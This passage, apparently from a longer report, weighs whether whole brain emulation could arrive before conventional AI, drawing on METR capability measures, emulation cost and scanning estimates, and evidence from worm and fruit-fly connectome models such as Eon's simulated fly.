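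A computer can check answers in mathematics, which makes it unusually easy to train AI to do it well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers a somewhat wider range of work, most of it in software. Its main measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers timed people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days for a skilled person, for public models on tasks with checkable answers.

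The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than usual, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the true figure between about 12 and 62 hours.

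Models do much worse when success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

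The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work. Researchers give AI agents real freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 about a year later. This is a large improvement, although the model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

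Results from inside organisations are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

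Conventional AI does not yet do most of the cognitive work that people can do, but the shortfall looks small compared with the decades that emulation is likely to take. Closing a 41-fold gap would take a little over five doublings, or about 19 months if performance on real work improved as fast as METR's measure. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be much longer, but no existing emulation could attempt any of these tasks.

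Conventional AI also got this far with little help from neuroscience. The first artificial neural networks borrowed their basic idea from the brain, and convolutional networks, which long dominated computer vision, drew on studies of the visual system. Engineers and mathematicians developed most of what followed without neuroscience, including backpropagation (the method that trains nearly all neural networks) and the transformer (the design behind today's language models). Supporters of the brain route can reply that these two borrowings were unusually important and that conventional AI may one day need another. It may, but its developers would have to get stuck first, and they were still making progress at the end of 2026.

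### Why understanding might come before copying

The original appeal of emulation was that its builders would not need a theory of intelligence. Randal Koene, who works on fitting brain models to data, has become less confident of this. In an interview on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, he called the simple version "a bit naïve" because it assumes that researchers will collect the right data, convert them into the right parameters and put them into the right model. Each assumption needs testing, and to test a model of the hippocampus, for example, a region involved in memory, researchers need to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thinks a team could copy one person without understanding that particular person, but it would need to understand a great deal about human brains in general.

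Koene's concession is more persuasive because he wants emulation to succeed. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) introduces him as the founder and chief executive of Carboncopies. Testing an emulation may be even harder than he suggests, because scientists have no consensus on how good a copy would have to be, according to a researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT.

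In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, says he thinks a program that runs a copied brain would realistically have to look like ordinary AI software. It would have readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables, plus an enormous file of numbers containing one person's memories and beliefs. He does not think it is realistic to run the brain as a vast, uninterpretable list of neurons, each with coded properties and connections.

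But anyone who can write the second program doesn't need the file. They can start with blank connections and let the algorithms learn from scratch, as engineers do with other neural networks. The result would be brain-like AGI, which uses the brain's learning methods without copying any person's brain. Its builders would not have to scan 170 trillion synapses or work out how those synapses store one person's memories. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AGI to arrive before emulation, even if conventional AI stalls.

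His argument depends on the claim that a team can't copy a brain it doesn't understand. His best example comes from breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took about 20 years to explain how the individual cells produce it, even though the cells were unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model had to do. In the model that finally worked, published in 2008, the cells coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. No synapses or electrical junctions link the cells, so a team working only from a wiring diagram would have missed this mechanism and couldn't have learned from the diagram what was missing.

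Other cells respond to events from hours before. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it. A new taste starts two chemical changes in the insular cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. These probably keep the taste available for learning. An experimenter who assumes that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would get baffling results. Byrnes concedes that an emulation could do without this skill. But he suspects that something similar makes an idea easier to recall if one was thinking about it three hours ago, and a scientist would be worse off without that.

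Even tiny neural circuits are hard to explain. Biologists have known for decades how the roughly 30 neurons that control a lobster's stomach are wired, but they still can't fully explain how the circuit works.

These examples are good evidence that building behaviour up from individual cells is very hard. They are weaker evidence that conventional AI will come first, because most of them involve unusual cells or simple animals, and the cortex may be more regular. Byrnes also has to show that understanding the cortex is easier than copying it. He argues that the brain can't have more than a few thousand distinct working parts, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and those have to build the rest of the body too. That makes understanding the cortex seem possible, but nobody has done it yet, and his argument gives no estimate of how long it would take.

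*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* reaches a similar conclusion without requiring anyone to understand the whole cortex. Brain research advances in pieces, so scientists would have accurate models of single neurons, and perhaps learning rules for patches of cortex, long before they could emulate a whole person. AI companies could immediately use anything powerful in those pieces. For emulation to arrive first, decades of expensive research would have to produce almost nothing that an AI company could use. So far, however, the brain-training experiments have given AI companies little, so the early pieces may not be very powerful.

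### Whether a copy could manage with less

The economist Robin Hanson makes the opposite case in his book *The Age of Em*. He argues that the brain evolved to process signals, and that evolution would have made this processing robust by keeping it fairly separate from the cell's other activity. Researchers would then need to learn only how each type of cell turns inputs into outputs. Artificial ears already work this way, delivering useful signals without reproducing the ear's biology.

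This is a reasonable argument that emulation is possible, but it is a weak argument about timing, since Hanson allows up to a thousand years for researchers to understand brain cells in the necessary detail. The ear example also partly supports Byrnes. Engineers could build an artificial ear because they knew what an ear was for and could ask patients whether they heard anything.

A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a better reply, pointing out that no sensible project would start with a human. Researchers would first copy a fruit fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a chimpanzee, and compare each copy with the living animal on a series of tests. They can check whether a simulated mouse learns a maze at the normal rate without a theory of how mice learn mazes. If the chimpanzee copy worked, the commenter argues, the same method would probably work for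 a person.

That answers much of Koene's worry about testing, but it doesn't tell researchers how to repair a simulation that fails. If the simulated mouse fails the maze, they can't tell from the score which of billions of parameters is wrong, or whether the scan left out something essential. The researchers who studied oxytocin had a clear test from the start and still needed 20 years. And a simulated chimpanzee that learned as well as a real one would contain learning methods that AI companies would be very keen to extract.

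Another suggestion is to imitate the brain without modeling its cells. Researchers would surround a mouse with cameras and sensors, build a detailed virtual mouse, and train a network to control it exactly as the real brain controls the real body. This approach, a form of brain imitation learning, needs far less neuroscience but produces a simulation rather than an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes how a model with gaps filled in this way might behave like a particular person for 30 seconds, then gradually drift as its own, non-human way of learning took over. It is also much easier to train a network to be useful than to make it learn as humans do, so developers under commercial pressure would probably settle for usefulness and end up with something close to conventional AI.

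### Why Byrnes still wants a human connectome

Byrnes is still enthusiastic about mapping brains. Any route to copying a brain begins with a connectome, so he thinks work on one can start before the argument about understanding is settled.

Byrnes's main reason concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he says these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, and that researchers carefully study only about ten groups a year. At that rate, studying them all would take centuries. A connectome would show which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes the results would help engineers give AI humane motives.

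Byrnes expects a connectome to reveal much less about the cortex. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, so most of its detailed wiring records what one individual has learned. Small studies have already examined the repeated patterns that might show how the algorithm works. If he is right, mapping the whole brain would do little to hasten brain-like AGI. He also suggests that a bare-bones human connectome might arrive in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology disappoints, and that making sense of it would take several more years.

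### What an emulated hour would cost

Suppose all the scientific problems had been solved and a human emulation was ready to run. It would need somewhere between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 GPUs, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Taking 20,000 as a middle figure, and $2 as the price of renting one GPU for an hour, gives

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour.

A senior professional might cost $200 an hour. The emulation, running at human speed, would cost 200 times as much for the same amount of thinking.

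The simulation could perhaps run up to five times faster than a person on the same hardware, which would cut the cost to $8,000 per hour of work, or 40 times the professional's rate. Going much faster would be difficult because the model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but each GPU would need about 11 microseconds just to update its neurons, before exchanging signals with the others.

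The cost difference is even larger when the emulation is compared with conventional AI. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, and costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If the emulation took three hours to write the same memo, it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference, because a good memo might require the model to do a lot of hidden reasoning or make several attempts. But even if the model used 100 times as many tokens, the memo would cost no more than $9.

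| Input | Value used | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per emulation | 20,000 | A guess that assumes compressed data and the deletion of many weak synapses |
| Rental price per GPU | $2 an hour | A market price that could change quickly |
| Speed | 1 to 5 times human | A calculation that nobody has tested |
| Professional's cost | $200 an hour | A round figure for senior staff |
| AI price | $10 to $30 per million tokens | A typical price range for leading models |

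The cost depends mostly on the number of GPUs. Running the emulation would cost $80,000 an hour with 40,000 GPUs and $20,000 an hour with 10,000. These figures exclude the cost of scanning the brain, developing the model or simulating a body.

To match the professional's cost at human speed, the emulation would have to run on 100 GPUs. Together those hold 8 terabytes, which is less than half a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. The estimates above start from 128 bits (16 bytes) per synapse, and ordinary compression can't close a gap that large. If the price of hardware halved every three years, the emulation would match the professional's cost after about 23 years, but conventional AI would become cheaper too.

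The best hope for a cheap emulation is that most of the biological detail is unnecessary. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain. About 15 H100s can do that much arithmetic for $30 an hour. An emulation compressed that far would be cheaper than the professional, but nobody knows how to do this. The obvious method is to train a smaller network on the emulation's behaviour, but such a network might do the person's job without thinking the way the person does or changing over the years as the person would.

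The supply of GPUs would also limit emulation. The AI 2027 forecast projected that the world would have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 GPUs per emulation, all of them together could run 2,000 emulations. The GPUs for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model, if each copy needed 8 to 16 GPUs. An emulation would have to be extraordinarily good at its job to be as useful as that many AI workers, so people would probably run one only if they specifically wanted a human mind.

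### Forecasts for emulation and for conventional AI

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, has put a 50% chance on human brain emulation by 2064, a forecast that draws on the success of connectomics. Schons is more optimistic, but his date of the late 2040s depends on earlier projects succeeding. He first wants about $100 million to convincingly emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, which he thinks could take three to eight years. A mouse brain would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and then a human brain for tens of billions. He allows that human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the 2090s.

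If the human project cost $30 billion over 20 years, it would need $1.5 billion a year, but spending on emulation itself is probably only in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Dalrymple's hope of human emulations before 2040 assumes unlimited funding, so it is better evidence of what might be technically possible than of what is likely to happen. At today's level of spending, general AI will most likely arrive before anyone has scanned a whole human brain.

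Investors already put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, so they could change this, but they would have to prefer a project that might pay off in decades to one that already has customers.

Forecasts for conventional AI are much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

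These dates deserve caution. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the group gave only a 50% chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. The whole group then moved its forecast to 2027, mainly because of a METR report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Since the forecast moved this far in three months on one uncertain estimate, it could easily move back. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that it should.

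Conventional AI could arrive well after 2027 and still come before emulation. If full automation of white-collar work took 15 years longer than Lifland and colleagues think, it would arrive in the early 2040s, before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. For emulation to arrive first, conventional AI would have to stall for decades, or governments would have to stop its development while letting brain research continue.

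### Whether AI will speed up brain mapping

Supporters of emulation can reply that fast progress in AI helps emulation too. If AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it might also solve the problems that make emulation seem distant.

Software has already made proofreading, the most expensive step in mapping a mouse connectome, much cheaper. The Wellcome Trust estimated that this step would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The 80-fold saving from PATHFINDER software would reduce this to between $90 million and $260 million. Including imaging, the total would fall from at least $7.2 billion to between about $290 million and $560 million, so this software alone could make the project at least 25 times cheaper.

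The next improvement in proofreading will matter much less. Even if proofreading became free, imaging would still cost $200 to $300 million, so the total would fall by less than half. Once software has made proofreading cheap, most of the remaining cost is for microscopes, chemicals and people to handle tissue.

Those physical steps would be a huge job for a human brain. Technicians would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. For expansion microscopy, each block would spend roughly 12 hours setting in a gel, 4 hours in chemicals that loosen its proteins, 2 hours swelling, 12 hours in a second round of expansion and at least 4 hours taking up labels. Better software would not speed up these steps. At about an hour and a half of handling per block, the work would take 1.8 million hours, or around 1,000 people working for a year.

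With enough equipment, the chemical preparation would take only weeks, because laboratories can process thousands of blocks at once and robots could do much of the handling. Imaging can also be divided among microscopes, but even on the favourable estimate of 16,000 microscope-years, finishing in a month would take 192,000 microscopes. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Extra labels would increase the number needed. If an emulation needed 100 different proteins and each round of imaging could show five, the microscopes would have to scan the brain 20 times.

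AI could reduce the physical work indirectly. Better tracing software might work with coarser images, which are quicker to take, and a model that could predict a neuron's proteins from its shape would eliminate whole rounds of labelling. AI could also design better microscopes. Schons accepts that AI will speed up parts of the process enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in order. He adds that much of the necessary skill takes years of laboratory practice.

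Finding out how neurons change as they learn may be the slowest part. Human neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and some of the important changes take hours or days. Researchers usually have to destroy a cell to measure its molecules, so each cell shows only one moment. A very capable AI could choose better experiments or replace some of them with simulations, but it would have to check those simulations against living cells. It would also have reason to test the whole method on a mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain, and a team that later discovered it had failed to label an important protein could not label and scan that brain again.

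A general AI with billions of dollars to spend on brain emulation might finish in about six months if everything worked the first time, though a year or more seems more likely. That would be far faster than the forecasts above, which would help people who want emulation for medicine or to preserve a particular person. But it wouldn't make emulation a route to AGI, because the project would need AGI to begin with.

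## How much biological detail a copy must keep

Every estimate of what emulation would require depends on an assumption about how much of the brain the copy must include. If a wiring diagram and simple model neurons are enough, a team can scan a brain once with electron microscopes and ignore most of its chemistry. If the copy also needs receptor types, hormones, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the molecules involved in learning, the team must measure those too, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of them across a whole brain.

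Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a company that wants to upload people, argues in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that his company's simulated fly "shows how much information is captured by the architecture itself". Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, is more doubtful. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he objects that connectome models leave out the physical properties of neurons, the chemicals that modulate their signals, and the body.

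Both sides agree that the chemistry has some effect, but they disagree about whether a model can summarise it. If all neurons of one type behave nearly alike, researchers can measure a few and use the average for the rest, but if each neuron's chemistry matters individually, they have to measure every one. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a strictly empirical question, and the best evidence so far comes from worms and flies.

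### What a connectome leaves out

A computer stores a connectome as a large table of numbers. The entry A_ij is the number of synapses that neuron j makes onto neuron i. Some versions also give each entry a sign, positive if the synapses excite neuron i and negative if they inhibit it.

Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the table records the number of synapses but not how much current each one passes or how long the signal takes to arrive. It also omits each neuron's electrical properties, such as how much input the cell needs before it fires. He describes the table as a partial but important set of constraints.

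Even the sign of a connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, can be hard to work out. In mammals, some neurons release both an exciting and an inhibiting chemical, so the effect of a synapse depends on which one dominates. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give an example from the worm in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also sends a neuropeptide. A modeller who knew only about the wiring and the glutamate would give that connection the wrong sign.

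### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Biologists published the first connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 300 neurons, in 1986, after 15 years of tracing the neurons by hand. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles. The biologists had pieced it together from five worms of different ages and sexes. Laboratories have since produced about ten more datasets, each from a single worm, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the animal.

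OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Researchers had measured only a few of those channels, so the project used values from other species for the rest. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals in the model run only from the nervous system to the body, so the nervous system gets no feedback from the worm's movements. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects a model of the nervous system to a soft simulated body in a simulated environment, with signals running in both directions. It reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some basic use of the senses. Its neural connections never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

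The worm's history is weaker evidence that wiring is not enough than people often claim, because for most of the 40 years since its wiring was mapped, researchers also lacked other data they needed. They could not switch individual worm neurons on with light until 2005, and a crawling worm bends so much that software struggled to follow its cells from one image to the next. Even now, the recordings of freely moving worms that Zanichelli and colleagues describe cover about 150 neurons, for 16 minutes per animal.

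The light-activation study by Randi and colleagues is a much better test. It covered 113 worms and 66% of all possible pairs of head neurons. The researchers built a model from the connectome, activated the same neurons in it and compared its responses with those of the worms. The comparison allowed for signals that travel through several neurons in a row, so a response between two neurons with no direct link did not by itself count against the model.

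Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, and measured responses tended to be larger where the connectome model predicted large ones. But the predicted and measured responses agreed poorly overall. Randi and colleagues scored the agreement with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average response every time, and the connectome model scored below 0.

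The researchers first adjusted the strength and sign of every connection in the model to get the best fit, without adding any that were missing from the wiring diagram. The fit improved but stayed poor. They then repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and similar chemicals in the usual way. With most of those chemical messages gone, the measured signals followed the wiring more closely, as expected, but agreement was still poor. In normal worms, some of these messages took effect in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct connection.

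This is strong evidence that the worm's wiring diagram, with simple assumptions about its neurons, does not predict how signals spread. It is weaker evidence that neuropeptides explain the disagreement, since removing them left most of it in place. Part of the disagreement may be due to variation between trials. The same pair of neurons often responded on one trial and not the next, and sometimes the response changed sign. The worms were also held still and less active than normal ones, so the results may not fully describe a crawling worm.

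Some models include no biological detail. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained ordinary artificial networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Such a model is a simulation and isn't meant to work the way a worm does, but it sets a minimum standard for emulations, because a model built from the biology should predict at least as well.

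### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

The best result for those who think a copy needs mainly the brain's wiring comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult female fly. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, taken from earlier work. The connectome supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and software predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits. The only adjustable number was the effect of a single synapse. When a neuron fires, the input to each cell it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by the same amount if the synapses are inhibitory. That input fades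 with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the cell's voltage responds with a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

In the model, a neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage must rise by 7 millivolts. One spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, about nine milliseconds after it arrives. A resting neuron therefore needs input through roughly 160 synapses at once to fire (7 divided by 0.043). If the real neuron's threshold were 3 millivolts higher, it would need about 230. The microscope images don't show the threshold, so the model assumes that every neuron has the same one.

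The model is very crude, yet when Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the brain to MN9, the motor neuron that lifts a fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e suppresses feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both points. The findings were surprising because researchers had thought that these neurons attract flies to food.

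Another success came from the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated the cell, although one would expect both to do so from the wiring diagram alone. Recordings from real flies matched the model. The second group may have a weaker effect because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its signal. This explanation comes from the model, and nobody has tested it yet.

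The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the largest test was easy to score well on. In that test, the team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the feeding tube moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, was right about 10 of them, and missed 4 others, so it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused any movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them. On the remaining predictions, the model was 84% accurate, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

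The model's errors also suggest which biological details it lacks. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In a real brain, an inhibitory neuron can start a behaviour by quieting another inhibitor, and the model got one such case wrong. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which flies need to start feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. When they blocked a gene that the cell needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

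Wiring predicts neural responses well in the fly but badly in the worm, and part of the reason is probably biological. Most worm neurons are thought not to produce spikes, and the worm relies heavily on neuropeptides, with more than 300 of them and about 150 receptors. The tests were also very different. Randi and colleagues tested predictions of how strongly each neuron would respond, across most of the head. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all, in two well-studied reflexes with clear inputs and outputs, and they warn that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Nobody has run the worm test on a whole fly brain, and the fly model might do much worse on it.

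### The fly in a simulated body

On 8 March 2026 Andregg announced that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly". The company had connected the model from Shiu and colleagues to a simulated fly body. In Eon's video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and starts to eat.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is much more cautious. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the body has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads a few output neurons and moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

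That last step produces most of what makes the video look lifelike. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon reads only a few, including two for steering and one for walking speed. It chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body and describes some of these choices as arbitrary. The leg movements come from separate software trained to imitate the way flies walk. The simulated visual system is running, but Eon calls it somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

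Andregg also claims "91% behavior accuracy" without saying how it was measured. The number matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper. If it comes from there, it measures predictions about reflexes and individual neurons in a brain model without a body, not how closely the animal in the video behaves like a fly.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had already been working on an experiment that shows how misleading such videos can be. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, a combination they call a "digital sphinx". They trained a network by trial and error to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training.

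Turaga thinks that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now head of engineering at Eon, partly agrees, and told The Transmitter that he might prefer to call the fly a digital twin or an embodied model. Running the same demonstration with scrambled wiring would test Turaga's idea. The shuffling test in the 2024 paper suggests that the fly would fail to eat when it tasted sugar, but it would probably still walk well if something switched its walking on.

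Eon's fly is therefore reasonable evidence that wiring can select among a few simple behaviours, which the 2024 paper had largely shown already. It adds little evidence that wiring can control a body. This gap may be serious, because The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map in which local circuits throughout the nervous system work together to coordinate behaviour, and Eon replaced many of those circuits with trained software.

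### Fly brains that play video games

On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a more complete map, of a male fly's wiring, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals all the way to the motor neurons instead of guessing at that part, as Eon had to.

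HHMI Janelia and its partners released the data for free, and within days people were posting videos of fly brains playing games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes two. In one, each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and software maps the resulting activity to the game's controls. In the other, a fly brain plays *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumps around and repeatedly walks into walls.

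Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of those he could check don't show a full loop from sensation to action. The creator of a fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of slashing blocks in time to music, acknowledged that the system had overlearned one song, barely used the fly's visual input and failed on other songs. Some projects attach a second, flexible network to the connectome and train that network to play. Others adjust the strengths of the connectome's own connections until it plays well. Both kinds of training can produce the skill whether or not the fly's wiring contributes anything, as happened in the digital sphinx.

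*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist simulation of all 166,700 neurons in a fly's nervous system that receives images from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine measure its tilt and motor speeds, and the software feeds those signals into the neurons a fly uses for balance and leg position. The *Doom* and *Mario* systems have no such feedback from a body. The simulation runs about 1.5 times faster than real time on one consumer graphics card, so computing power is no longer an obstacle to simulating the fly.

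Training a network built from a connectome can still be useful research if it is compared with training other networks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the wiring of a whole fly brain as the structure of a network and trained it to move a simulated fly. It learned from less experience than the alternatives they tried, including networks with other kinds of wiring. This suggests that the fly's evolved wiring contains something useful, which is encouraging for people who want to borrow ideas from brains. The result doesn't show that the wiring would work without training, as it would have to in a copy.

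### Why mammals may need more detail

Flies are a favourable case for the idea that wiring is enough. Their brains vary little between animals, and Mineault notes that wiring drives function in the fly, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass. Activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, and a modeller can see how from the connections. Cortex that gets its abilities from years of experience may look much less orderly, and small differences in synapse strength may matter more because they store what the animal has learned.

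Models of larger brains are also harder to check. Shiu and colleagues could test predictions about individual cell types because fly biologists have spent decades breeding flies in which they can switch a chosen type on or off. The largest mouse recordings cover about 1% of the brain's neurons. In people the share is far smaller, and researchers can't freely switch neurons on and off. So a model of a mammal's brain has many more unknown parameters than a model of a fly's, and researchers have much less data to determine them.

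No mammalian model has come close to the fly results. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mammalian work so far consists of detailed models of small pieces of cortex, in which software has to infer much of the wiring, and very large simulations that test the hardware. The two human-scale simulations described earlier belong to the second group.

Current hardware is sufficient to simulate a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, depending on how detailed the model is, and that a model of the whole brain would fit in one or two terabytes of memory. Four to seven current high-end AI chips hold that much. If the simplest neuron models were good enough, researchers would lack only the mouse connectome. Otherwise, they would also need to know what detail to add, which is hard to learn from the mouse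 because nobody can record most of its neurons.

### Why a frozen emulation cannot learn

Nearly all these models are frozen emulations, or parts of one, in which the connections never change. This limitation matters more for AGI than anything discussed so far. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories.

The fly model cannot learn from experience. A burst of input raises a neuron's voltage, but the voltage then leaks away, and less than 2% of the effect is left after a tenth of a second. Nothing else in the model changes, because the number of synapses and the effect of each one are fixed. If the simulated fly is given sugar a thousand times, it will respond to the next drop exactly as it did to the first, apart from any random noise in the input.

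A network with frozen connections can hold information for a while if its neurons keep exciting one another in a loop, as the compass neurons do. But the information is lost when the activity stops. To learn, the network has to change its connections, so the model needs a rule for how they change.

The best-known family of rules is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A common version is

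Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋) when the receiving neuron fires first

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength and Δt is the time between the two spikes. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change in each direction, and the two τ constants set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart.

Suppose A₊ is 1%, τ₊ is 20 milliseconds and the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one. The synapse gains 1% × e^(−0.5), or about 0.6%. If that happens 60 times in a minute and the changes simply add up, it gains 36%. If the true value of A₊ were 1.2%, it would gain 44%. An error too small to notice in one pairing becomes substantial within a minute, and an emulation would run for years.

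Real synapses are also more complicated than this. Some changes fade in seconds and others build up over hours, and chemicals such as dopamine can determine whether a change happens at all. In the *Doom* demonstration, taking damage stimulates two of the fly's dopamine cells, an idea borrowed from biology. But the fly can learn from this stimulation only if the model includes a rule by which dopamine alters synapses. In a network with fixed synapses, the stimulation only makes some neurons fire.

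Researchers have many rules that reproduce how synapses respond to a particular kind of stimulation in the laboratory. They don't know whether the same rules hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. It also isn't obvious how to include sleep, stress, hormones or drugs in rules fitted to one kind of stimulation, though all of these affect what people remember.

### Why learning rules are hard to measure

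The ideal way to find a learning rule would be to examine the same synapse before and after an animal learns something. Methods that show every synapse can't do this because they only work on dead tissue.

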